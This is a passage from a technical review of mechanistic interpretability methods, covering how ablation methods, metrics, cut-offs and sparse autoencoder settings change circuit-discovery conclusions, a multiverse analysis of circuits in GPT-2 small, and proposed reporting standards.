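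Researchers can report results at several cut-offs instead of one. *LAWFUL* (2026) adds components until the circuit reaches a target share of the model's score, and repeats this for targets from 0.3 to 0.9. Readers can then see which components appear at low targets and which appear only at high ones.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) looked for the parts of a circuit that remain when the cut-off changes. The study used attribution graphs, which show how strongly the features active on one prompt affect one another. Researchers prune these graphs with a version of the 80% rule, keeping enough nodes and edges to cover a chosen share of the total influence. Parekh pruned each graph with nine combinations of node and edge shares. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B.

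In a larger grid of 25 settings, edges that survived every setting had about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one, partly because every setting prunes by influence. An activation patching test on 20 prompts is better evidence. Parekh took the nodes of the circuit common to all settings and replaced their activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 logits, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for other nodes of similar influence. So the graphs seem to have a stable core, at least for short factual prompts.

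### What goes into the score?

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic study of the choices behind these scores. Zhang and Nanda patched activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt, one component at a time, and measured how far each patch restored the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean.

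Their main test was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary". One way to corrupt the prompt is to replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Another is to add random noise to the numbers that represent the second "John".

With probability as the metric, the swap and noise each detected six of 13 heads that earlier work had placed in the circuit, but not the same six. The swap detected one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output and one of the two that work against the right answer. Noise detected none of the copying heads and both of the opposing ones.

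Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model instead of just removing information. The name-copying heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name on normal prompts, but with noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that direct them brought back the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

The choice between noise and swapped prompts also affected a well-known claim about where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Earlier work using noise had found that this happens in the early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was two to five times lower with swapped prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swapped prompts gave the sharper peak.

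The choice of which tokens to corrupt also affects which components count as important. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the earlier names in the IOI sentence instead of the second "John", they found all three name-copying heads with almost every technique.

### Can the metric hide a component?

Probability can't fall below zero, which makes harmful components hard to detect. In the swapped IOI prompts, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03. Restoring a head that works against that answer could therefore lower the average probability by at most 0.03. The cut-off was −0.027, and one such head scored −0.022, so it didn't count as important. Logit difference has no such lower limit, and the same head passed the cut-off when Zhang and Nanda used that metric.

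The choice of metric can also reverse which token position appears more important. In Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiment with noise, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

Accuracy is an even coarser measure of importance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a model that scores 0.0% on an arithmetic task, so no ablation can lower its accuracy. On a copying task where it scores 99.5%, an ablation can weaken the model's confidence without changing any answers.

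### What should replace the removed activation?

Besides zero, the average and the value from another prompt, a component's output can be replaced with the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). The choice matters because zero ablation removes a head's average output along with its variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, while mean ablation leaves the average in place. Suppose that one head in the Gemma study pushes the model to answer "yes" or "no" rather than something else, whatever the statement. Its output would be nearly the same on every prompt, so it could look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the behaviour under study includes choosing the kind of answer to give.

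*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because the mean ablations it tried often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. It therefore claims only that the model needs the heads' complete output. That interpretation is fair, but the choice of method depended partly on the results.

Some findings hold under both zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school maths problems. Removing them lowered the score by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, compared with about 6 points for five random heads. Performance on general tasks fell by 1 point with either method. These results don't show whether a search using mean ablation would have picked the same five heads.

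*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that its selected heads still mattered when zero ablation replaced mean ablation, but that the faithfulness scores became more variable.

Some variations in method are errors. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* examines a natural way to program "set head 5 to zero", which is to blank out a slice of the attention layer's final output. The layer has already mixed its heads together by that point, so the slice contains parts of all of them. On the copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.06 with those from a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. If a paper reports only "we zero-ablated each head", readers can't tell which method it used.

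### How faithful is the best-known circuit?

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the same choices. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies, and the table shows how each one evaluated its circuit. "Restore" means putting normal activations into the circuit during a run on an altered prompt, and "ablate" means replacing everything outside the circuit during a normal run.

| Subject of the study | Units | Value inserted | Tokens | Procedure |
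|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | nodes (heads, neurons) | from the normal prompt | all | restore |
| Recall of facts | nodes (layers) | from the normal prompt | specific | restore |
| IOI | nodes (heads) | mean | specific | ablate |
| Automated search (ACDC) | edges | from an altered prompt | all | ablate |
| Python documentation | nodes (heads) | from the normal prompt | all | restore |
| Choosing a later year | paths | from an altered prompt | all | ablate |
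| Athletes' sports | paths | from an altered prompt | specific | ablate |

Miller and colleagues then re-tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The original study had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, using the choices in the table. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Inserting activations from another prompt instead of the mean lowered the scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes (p = 0.00001). Ablating at every token also lowered them. Some combinations scored above 100% because the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name was larger than the full model's, and others scored below 0% because the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

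The original study described its circuit as a set of edges at particular tokens, so the test that best matches its hypothesis ablates edges at those tokens. That test gave a median well above 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit described by its edges should be tested on edges, so ablating edges is the better option here.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original IOI study divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

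Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on most prompts.

The choice of inserted values can affect the score even of a circuit that does nothing. In the study of athletes, the model chooses among three sports. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with averages, it got about a third of the answers right, the same as random guessing. When they inserted activations from a prompt about another athlete, it scored 0%, because that athlete always played a different sport.

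To test whether one of the answers was wrong, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of them calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. It has a connection that carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Inserting the activation from another input preserves it, so the connection can be left out. Miller and colleagues scored three automated search methods against the circuit defined by the same kind of ablation the methods used, and all three recovered it perfectly. An earlier study had scored them against the zero-ablation circuit and found errors.

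### Do equally accurate circuits share their parts?

The size of a component's effect also varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. When they used the faster gradient-based estimates that researchers usually rely on, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

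When a cut-off determines which components are included, this noise can change the circuit. The worked example has heads with effects of 0.11 and 0.09. If each effect's standard deviation across prompts equals its mean, then with 100 independent prompts the estimate for the 0.11 head would fall below the 0.10 cut-off about 18% of the time, and the estimate for the 0.09 head would rise above it about 13% of the time.

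Méloux and colleagues then varied how the gradient method estimates effects, how it combines them across prompts, and what value it inserts, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one task, the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The table compares each circuit with the most typical one, which had 28 edges and an error of 0.19. The numbers of shared edges were calculated from the published sizes and overlaps.

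| Edges in circuit | Error | Edges shared with the typical circuit | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.086 |
| 17 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.098 |
| 33 | 0.41 | 14 | 0.298 |
| 23 | 0.20 | 15 | 0.417 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 13 | 0.419 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 |

The 10-edge circuit has almost the same error as the typical one but shares only three edges with it. Méloux and colleagues conclude that different settings select different artefacts of noisy scores.

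These circuits are very small, though, and their overlap partly reflects their sizes. A 10-edge circuit can't have an overlap above 0.36 with a 28-edge one. In the last row, all 16 edges are in the typical circuit, so the two settings differ only in how many edges they keep. Resampling the prompts also changes the circuit. With the settings fixed, circuits from resampled prompts overlapped by only 0.33 on average in this model and task, so a low overlap between two settings isn't due only to the settings.

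There is also reason to doubt that the circuits work. Their errors in this model were between 0.69 and 0.82 on IOI, and between 0.73 and 0.76 on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. Circuits that give a different answer from the model on seven prompts out of ten explain its behaviour poorly, so disagreement between them is less worrying.

The five circuits with an error of 0.20 range from 10 to 23 edges, yet they also have the same KL divergence from the full model to two significant figures. In all five cases, the researchers replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt. The few edges in each circuit probably barely affect the output, and the score mainly reflects those replacements. If so, equal errors don't show that different circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

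GPT-2 small is a fairer test because its errors on IOI were only 0.10 to 0.14. Three of the seven settings produced the same 20-edge circuit, but another produced a 5-edge circuit with an error of 0.10 that shared only one edge with it, an overlap of 0.042. So the instability also affects circuits with low error, although several reasonable settings can produce the same circuit.

### How many latents pass a dominance threshold?

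The same problem arises when researchers count latents. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* examines how latents could direct attention in the next layer. It calculates a score $s_{ij}$ for how strongly latent $i$ would make an attention head look at latent $j$, and converts the scores into shares:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

A latent counts as a "query specialist" if its ten largest shares add up to more than 0.95 in at least one head. In Gemma-2-9B, whose dictionary has 16,384 latents, 53.82% are query specialists, compared with 9.75% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose dictionary has 32,768.

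The arithmetic shows how the larger dictionary could be partly responsible, as the paper suggests. Suppose a latent has a score of 13 with one other latent and 0 with all the rest. Its largest share is 0.964 in a dictionary of 16,384, which passes, and 0.931 in a dictionary of 32,768, which fails. If the larger dictionary also split the latent into two halves, each with a score of 6.5, each half's largest share would drop much further, to about 0.02.

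The two models differ in more than dictionary width, so this comparison shows only a possible effect of width. The gap between them also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.25 raises the shares to 79.73% for Gemma and 28.83% for the other model, which reduces the ratio between them from 5.5 to 2.8.

The study's other classification shows that some conclusions can hold across thresholds even when the counts change. It labels a latent "semantic" if the words it promotes are similar in spelling and meaning and the latent's effect is concentrated on a few of them. None of these measures has a natural cut-off, so the researchers tried looser and stricter ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of semantic latents fell from 50.5% to 10.0% as the cut-offs tightened. At every setting, though, semantic latents were more common in the early and final layers than in the middle, and the ranking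 of layers correlated at 0.95 or higher with the ranking at the original cut-off.

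## How far do conclusions move when all the choices vary together?

Most of the experiments so far changed one or two choices and held the rest fixed, so they can't show how far a conclusion moves when all the choices vary together. Psychologists approach that question with a *multiverse analysis*, which runs a study under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. Mahale, whose cut-off rule came up in the last section, ran one for circuit discovery.

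The motive came from the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document how their high-risk systems reach decisions. A circuit is one possible form of evidence, but Mahale argues that it is of little use if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would give a different explanation.

### What did Mahale vary?

Mahale studied GPT-2 small on IOI, the task from the last section in which the model chooses between two names. Mahale used the software that Miller and colleagues released with their study of faithfulness, and took every option from a published implementation.

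| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective for scoring edges | 7 |
| Ablation method | 7 |
| Kind of altered prompt (used by five of the ablation methods) | 4 |
| Metric | 4 |
| Cut-off | 3 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which picks the prompts | 5 |

Mahale combined five ablation methods with four kinds of altered prompt and added two methods that need no altered prompt, which gives 22 ways to ablate. Combining these with the objectives, wordings and seeds gives 1,540 searches, and the metrics and cut-offs bring the total to 18,480 specifications. A software error crashed all 220 searches for one objective. Mahale left the error unrepaired because the software was part of what the study tested, and ran the remaining 15,840 specifications.

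Each search returns a circuit drawn from the model's 32,491 edges. A short program then turns the circuit into one of nine possible statements, each combining the band of layers that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late) with its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale used a fixed program because a language model would have added its own variation to the statements.

The cut-off discarded 52% of the specifications, leaving 7,561 with a statement. Mahale preregistered the analysis and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome.

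### How often do two specifications disagree?

The *flip rate* is the probability that two specifications, drawn at random, give different statements. If $N$ specifications give a statement and $n_c$ of them give statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Suppose ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements. There are $10 \times 9 = 90$ ordered pairs, and $5 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 28$ of them agree. The flip rate is $1 - 28/90 = 0.689$. Half of the specifications support the most common statement, so its share is 0.5.

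Across the 7,561 specifications, the flip rate was 0.73 (95% interval 0.725 to 0.738), close to its maximum of about 0.89, which it would reach if all nine statements were equally common. The most common statement, from 41% of specifications, was that the behaviour is in early layers, in a distributed circuit. The second most common, from 28%, was that it is in late layers, in a sparse circuit. Regardless of circuit type, 48% of specifications placed the behaviour in early layers and 44% in late layers.

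The circuits behind the statements also had little in common. The median pair shared 4% of its edges.

### Does fixing one choice help?

Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs of specifications that agree on one choice.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.732 |
| Metric | 0.594 |
| Ablation method | 0.701 |
| Objective | 0.702 |
| Cut-off | 0.707 |
| Kind of altered prompt | 0.709 |
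| Wording of the prompts | 0.723 |
| Seed | 0.731 |

The choice of metric matters most, but the flip rate is still 0.59 when two analysts use the same metric. That figure mostly describes comprehensiveness (how much damage removing the circuit does), which accounts for about 77% of the pairs that share a metric. Its share is so high because nearly all of its specifications produced a circuit, while most of those using the other metrics didn't. The other metrics were logit difference, KL divergence and sufficiency (how well the circuit works alone).

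The table only covers fixing one choice at a time, so it can't show what two analysts would gain by agreeing on several. Agreeing on both the ablation method and the kind of altered prompt looks promising, because the interaction between them accounts for 79% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and size has a larger effect on the flip rate than any single choice.

Circuit size is a result of the seven choices, not one of them, because the cut-off rule decides how many edges to keep. Mahale separated out the effect of size by leaving the size class out of the statement and by comparing only circuits with the same number of edges.

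| Content of the statement | Any two circuits | Two circuits of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and size class | 0.732 | 0.275 |
| Layers only | 0.573 | 0.271 |

When size can't contribute in either way, analysts still disagree about the layers in 27% of pairs. That figure is an average over circuits of very different sizes, of which a third have only 10 edges, more than a quarter have 10,000, and the rest lie in between. Pairs of circuits that both have 5,000 edges or both have 10,000 make up 40% of the same-size pairs, and they never disagree because all circuits of each of those sizes led to the same statement. Among the smaller circuits, the rate is about 45%.

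### Are the circuits any better than random ones?

For comparison, Mahale drew random sets of edges with the same sizes as the real circuits and ran them through the same program. Over all pairs, the random circuits disagreed less often than the real ones (a flip rate of 0.68 against 0.73). Taken at face value, this would mean that circuit discovery is less consistent than choosing edges at random.

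The table shows the rates for pairs of the same size.

| Edges | Specifications | Real circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 489 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

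A random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLPs in the model, so the program produces the same statement for every such circuit. These draws make up 45% of the random pool, so about 20% of all random pairs agree for this reason alone. Real circuits touch every head and MLP only at 5,000 edges, and the same effect accounts for about 13% of real pairs. The large random circuits therefore lower the overall rate of disagreement without being informative.

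With size held fixed, the average is 0.27 for real circuits and 0.42 for random ones, so the order reverses. Mahale concludes that discovered circuits do carry information, and the table supports this for circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits still agree more often, but only because they are spread over the whole model.

### How much depends on Mahale's own choices?

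The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered but not run a replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture.

The cut-off removed almost none of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, but 63% to 78% of those that used each of the other metrics. As a result, comprehensiveness makes up 52% of the surviving specifications, although it was meant to be a quarter of the grid. A different cut-off rule would have produced a different mixture, whose flip rate is unknown.

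Mahale also wrote the program that produces the statements. Changing the boundaries between size classes had little effect, with flip rates between 70% and 77% across nine alternatives that kept a size class. Changing the content of the statement mattered more. The simplest version, written for a person affected by a decision, has only two possible values. It flipped in 40% of pairs, and its more common value had a share of 73%.

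The contrast between early and late layers is smaller than it sounds. Mahale's counts imply that most of the "early, distributed" statements come from very large circuits. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 edges gave the same statement, which must be "early, distributed" because circuits that large can't be sparse and no other non-sparse statement has that many members. Each of these circuits contains 31% of the model's edges. "Early layers" poorly describes a circuit that spans most of the network, and an analyst would probably not offer it as an explanation. A sparse circuit in late layers could also be part of the same process, since GPT-2 small solves this task partly with heads that direct the later heads that copy the name.

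Combining published options can produce a bad analysis, which weakens Mahale's defence that every option in the grid comes from published code. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of the choices made by AI agents that analyse data, cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's criticism that most multiverse analyses don't justify the alternatives they include. For example, Mahale's smallest circuits gave the right answer on about 51% of prompts, which is no better than guessing if the scoring compares the two names. Comprehensiveness measures only the damage from removing a circuit, so a circuit can score well on it without being able to do the task alone.

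The grid could also be too narrow. Mahale calls the measured flip rate a lower bound because the software doesn't offer ablation with the least damaging constant. But extra options could lower the rate instead, for instance if they all led to the most common statement.

### Could the different circuits be one mechanism?

A network may have several routes to the same answer. A search that keeps as few edges as possible will keep one route and remove the others, and a small change in the data or settings can change which one it keeps. Two circuits could then share few edges and still describe the same computation, and the flip rate would measure only changes in which version the search returned.

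Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", and must predict "D". They drew the words from four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a mixed control as a fifth condition. For each model and condition, they ran the ACDC search on three fresh samples, which gave 75 circuits.

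In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from repeating the search. Circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.37, which made them look specialised, but circuits for the same band overlapped by only 0.39.

To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. If the added edges were specialised, they should help mainly on that band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others, a ratio of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 81% to 97%.

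Swapping activations gave the same result. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the final token's residual stream with the one from a different prompt, the model's output followed the inserted activation. How often this happened differed by no more than 0.4 points between prompt pairs from the same band and pairs from different bands.

They also checked that their method could detect a real difference by training tiny transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. The circuits for these two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

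The result rests on only one family of models and two simple tasks. In the verb agreement task, the added edges helped other bands nearly as much as their own. The result is also weaker under mean ablation, where the ratio for the largest model fell to 66%. In that test, though, the added edges raised accuracy by only 14 points, and the difference between bands was not statistically significant.

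Measuring accuracy differently would have hidden much of the variation. Some studies test a circuit by keeping all of a component's outgoing edges if any of its edges is in the circuit. In the largest model, the shared core's accuracy was 85 points higher on this test than on one that kept only the selected edges.

### Does Mahale's answer settle it?

Mahale replies that the circuits in the grid are not interchangeable, because they get different prompts right. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt was answered correctly 60% of the time, but some agreement is expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

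$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. If each circuit is right on 80% of prompts, $p_e$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Observed agreement of 0.68 then gives a kappa of 0, and observed agreement of 0.84 gives 0.5. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, and between 0.016 and 0.047 when compared at a fixed size, so knowing which prompts one circuit gets right is almost no help in predicting which ones another gets right.

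This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Pythia circuits also had low kappas and still passed the tests of shared function. Their kappas were near zero for pairs from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands. A circuit that is right on 95% of prompts makes few errors, and if those errors depend on incidental details of the search, two versions of the same mechanism will fail on different prompts. A kappa near zero therefore doesn't show that two circuits use different mechanisms.

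Mahale's 10-edge circuits agreed with one another on 52% of prompts and were right on 51%. They don't share a mechanism, probably because few of them have one that works.

The two studies also started from circuits of different quality. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, every circuit in the four larger Pythia models recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's grid includes circuits that perform at about the level of guessing, and the searches behind it rank edges by gradient-based estimates. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method on the copying task, its circuits were as large as ACDC's but recovered 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC.

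So the results are compatible, because circuits that work well can have different edges and still compute the same thing, while analysts who follow published settings can still end up with circuits that work badly and differ from one another. The missing experiment is to run the transfer tests on the accurate circuits in Mahale's grid.

Some differences between circuits on this task seem to be real. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into clusters that depended heavily on the order of the names, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. Averaging over such prompts would mix two mechanisms. But this probably explains little of Mahale's flip rate, which fell by less than 0.01 when the prompt wording was fixed.

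### Does a unique explanation have to exist?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, removed two possible sources of disagreement between analysts, noisy estimates and poor circuits, by using networks small enough to check every possibility. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the field's own criteria for a valid explanation.

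One of their networks has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network perfectly. They also found 25 ways to read circuits as logic gates that exactly matched the neurons' activations.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for each inside the network:

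$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B) \qquad\qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

Both formulas give the right answer, but they take different steps. When both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1 in the first formula, while both bracketed terms in the second are 0. The researchers tested whether changing the neurons assigned to a step had exactly the effect that the formula predicts. Both formulas passed, with a total of 159 perfect ways to map their steps onto neurons, so the standard tests can't show which of the two the network uses.

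These networks are tiny, and fewer explanations might fit a language model. But more data or better estimates won't remove the ambiguity in the tiny networks, because all of those explanations already score perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure. Any explanation that works is enough for predicting or changing a network's behaviour, but understanding how the network works may require stricter criteria that rule out all but one explanation, or several kinds of evidence that agree. Auditors probably need something closer to this understanding. If a company attributes a behaviour to early layers and an inspector attributes it to late ones, the disagreement is still a problem even if both circuits predict the same outputs.

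### Has anyone crossed layer, pooling, width and L0?

Mahale's grid covers circuits, so it contains none of the choices that matter most for probes and sparse autoencoders. No published study appears to vary layer, pooling, dictionary width and L0 together and measure how often a conclusion changes, though several vary two or three of these choices together.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to varying all the choices together in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They trained classifiers on SAE latents to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They varied the layer, the dictionary width, the way of combining latents across tokens, and whether to reduce each latent to on or off. Middle layers usually did slightly better than early or late ones, and the gap between the best ways of combining latents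 was typically small. They always chose the dictionary with the L0 closest to 100, so the study can't show whether sparsity would change either result. It also measures classifier performance, which can stay the same even if the classifiers rely on different latents.

The best layer can depend on the pooling rule. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested every layer of 25 small text models on 13 datasets. With mean pooling, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs. With the special summary token that BERT-style models add to each text, it was in the last third in 67% of runs. A claim that a type of information is "strongest in late layers" could therefore be a result of the pooling rule. The best layer was modestly more accurate than the final one, by 3 points on average across 383 combinations of model, dataset and readout.

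Other conclusions hold when the choices vary together. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on a model that reads another model's answer, to detect made-up claims in that answer. It reports that averaging over the answer's tokens beat reading a single token at all 28 combinations of layer and reading model. The choice of layer therefore can't reverse the result within the upper half of each model, the only part the sweep covered.

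*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries on Pythia-160M at every combination of three widths and three L0 levels, measuring reconstruction and similarity across random seeds. It doesn't examine what a researcher would conclude from those dictionaries. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) holds L0 near 80 and finds that, for every type of SAE it covers, latents in wider dictionaries activate less reliably on texts similar to those that define them.

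*Less is Enough* (2026), which uses SAE latents to choose training data, takes the more usual approach of varying one choice at a time. Its checks vary dictionary width with L0 fixed, then L0 with width fixed, and the method wasn't very sensitive to either. Checks of this kind could miss a problem that arises only when a wide dictionary is combined with a low L0.

Testing every combination of choices in the Gemma study would take little compute. Its four layers, three pooling rules, four widths and three values of L0 make 144 specifications, and Google has already published the 48 dictionaries required.

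## What should a study report, and what should it sweep?

Running all 144 specifications would show how much the Gemma result varies, but few published studies run such a sweep. Readers usually have to judge a result from a description of one specification, so what that description includes matters a lot.

### What do papers disclose now?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues, for *identification assumptions*, the conditions that must hold before an experiment can show what causes a behaviour. Suppose patching an attention head flips a model's answer. To conclude that the model normally uses that head, a researcher has to assume that the patch didn't activate a usually dormant route.

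None of the ten papers had a section listing its assumptions. Six discussed some of their assumptions, and the other four stated none. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Eight used a score such as faithfulness fully or partly in place of stated assumptions.

Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They also had two people code a larger set of 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions. This adds little to the finding, because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether the main text has such a section.

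The audit covers assumptions rather than settings. Noël's audit of five papers covers the token position of an ablation, but nobody appears to have counted how many papers explain their choice of layer, width or L0. Reporting settings is related to reporting assumptions, though, because a researcher who reports a truth latent from one dictionary is assuming that other reasonable dictionaries would have a similar one. A sweep over widths tests that assumption. Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions and, for each important one, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.

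### What belongs on the reporting list?

For each choice, readers need to know the value used, the options tried, how the researcher chose between them, and which data she used to choose. The researcher in the Gemma study might fill in the list like this:

| Choice | Value used | Options tried | How she chose | Data used to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 17, counting from 0 | 9, 17, 22, 29 | highest probe AUROC | 500 validation statements |
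| Tokens | full stop | full stop only | in advance, because only the full stop follows the whole statement | none |
| Width | 64,000 | 16,000; 64,000 | Google's advice, with the smaller one as a check | none |
| L0 | 50 | 50 only | Google's advice | none |
| Threshold | ablation lowers the logit difference by at least 10% | 5%; 10% | in advance | none |

The list shows whether a layer did best in a comparison or was the only one tried. The last column lets readers check whether the test statements also influenced the choice. She should also publish the results for the options she tried and rejected, since "layers 9, 22 and 29 did worse" could mean a difference of 0.01 or 0.3.

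Some rows need more detail. For tokens, the researcher should state which ones the probe read in training, how she combined its scores when applying it, and at which positions she ablated. If she trained the dictionary herself, she should say whether L0 rose or fell during training, because that can change the latents. She should also report how many components pass a looser and a stricter threshold.

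Noël recommends four practices for studies that ablate latents:

- Report the token position and how many positions the researcher tested per latent.
- Divide each effect by the size of the change to the residual stream.
- Drop special tokens before pooling any statistic, and check that the dictionary's explained variance is what it should be.
- Report the range of results across several dictionaries, instead of a single comparison.

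Publishing the raw effects as well as the divided ones would be safer, since the two measure different things and can point in opposite directions. Studies should also report the amount of test text. Noël withdrew five claims during the project, and reports that every mechanism that held up on 96 sequences failed on 384, even though each had been statistically significant.

Even a full list of settings can't reveal software errors. Noël fixed a fault in the program that sampled latents, but the analysis kept reading the old files. As a result, one comparison between two amounts of text used two sets of 240 latents with only 7 in common. Readers can find such errors only if the researcher publishes the code and raw results.

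For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the original prompts with replacement at least 100 times, repeating the whole search on each new set, and calculating the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average is above 0.8. Two 20-edge circuits that share 18 edges have an overlap of 0.82, and two that share 17 have an overlap of 0.74, so the threshold allows about two edges in twenty to change.

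This standard is demanding, since the average in their own experiments was 0.56. It also tests only stability. A circuit can pass because a biased method makes the same mistake every time, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with little overlap can still do the same computation. Resampling also leaves the researcher's choices fixed, so Méloux and colleagues separately recommend varying the settings and the strength of the intervention. If a mechanism appears only under particular settings, researchers should report that.

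Mahale proposes a rule for evidence that a company files with a regulator. The company lists the defensible options for each choice, with a citation for each, and publishes a fixed program that turns every result into a statement. It may file the evidence only if the most common statement comes from a large enough share of specifications:

$$\frac{\max_c n_c}{N} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of specifications that give statement $c$, $N$ is the number that give any statement, and $\alpha$ is the tolerated disagreement. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The share for the circuits that choose between two names was 41%.

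The rule also requires the company to report how many specifications gave no statement. This matters because Mahale's cut-off removed more than half of the 15,840 specifications that ran. The most common statement came from 41% of the remaining specifications, or 20% of all that ran.

### How does a multiverse analysis work?

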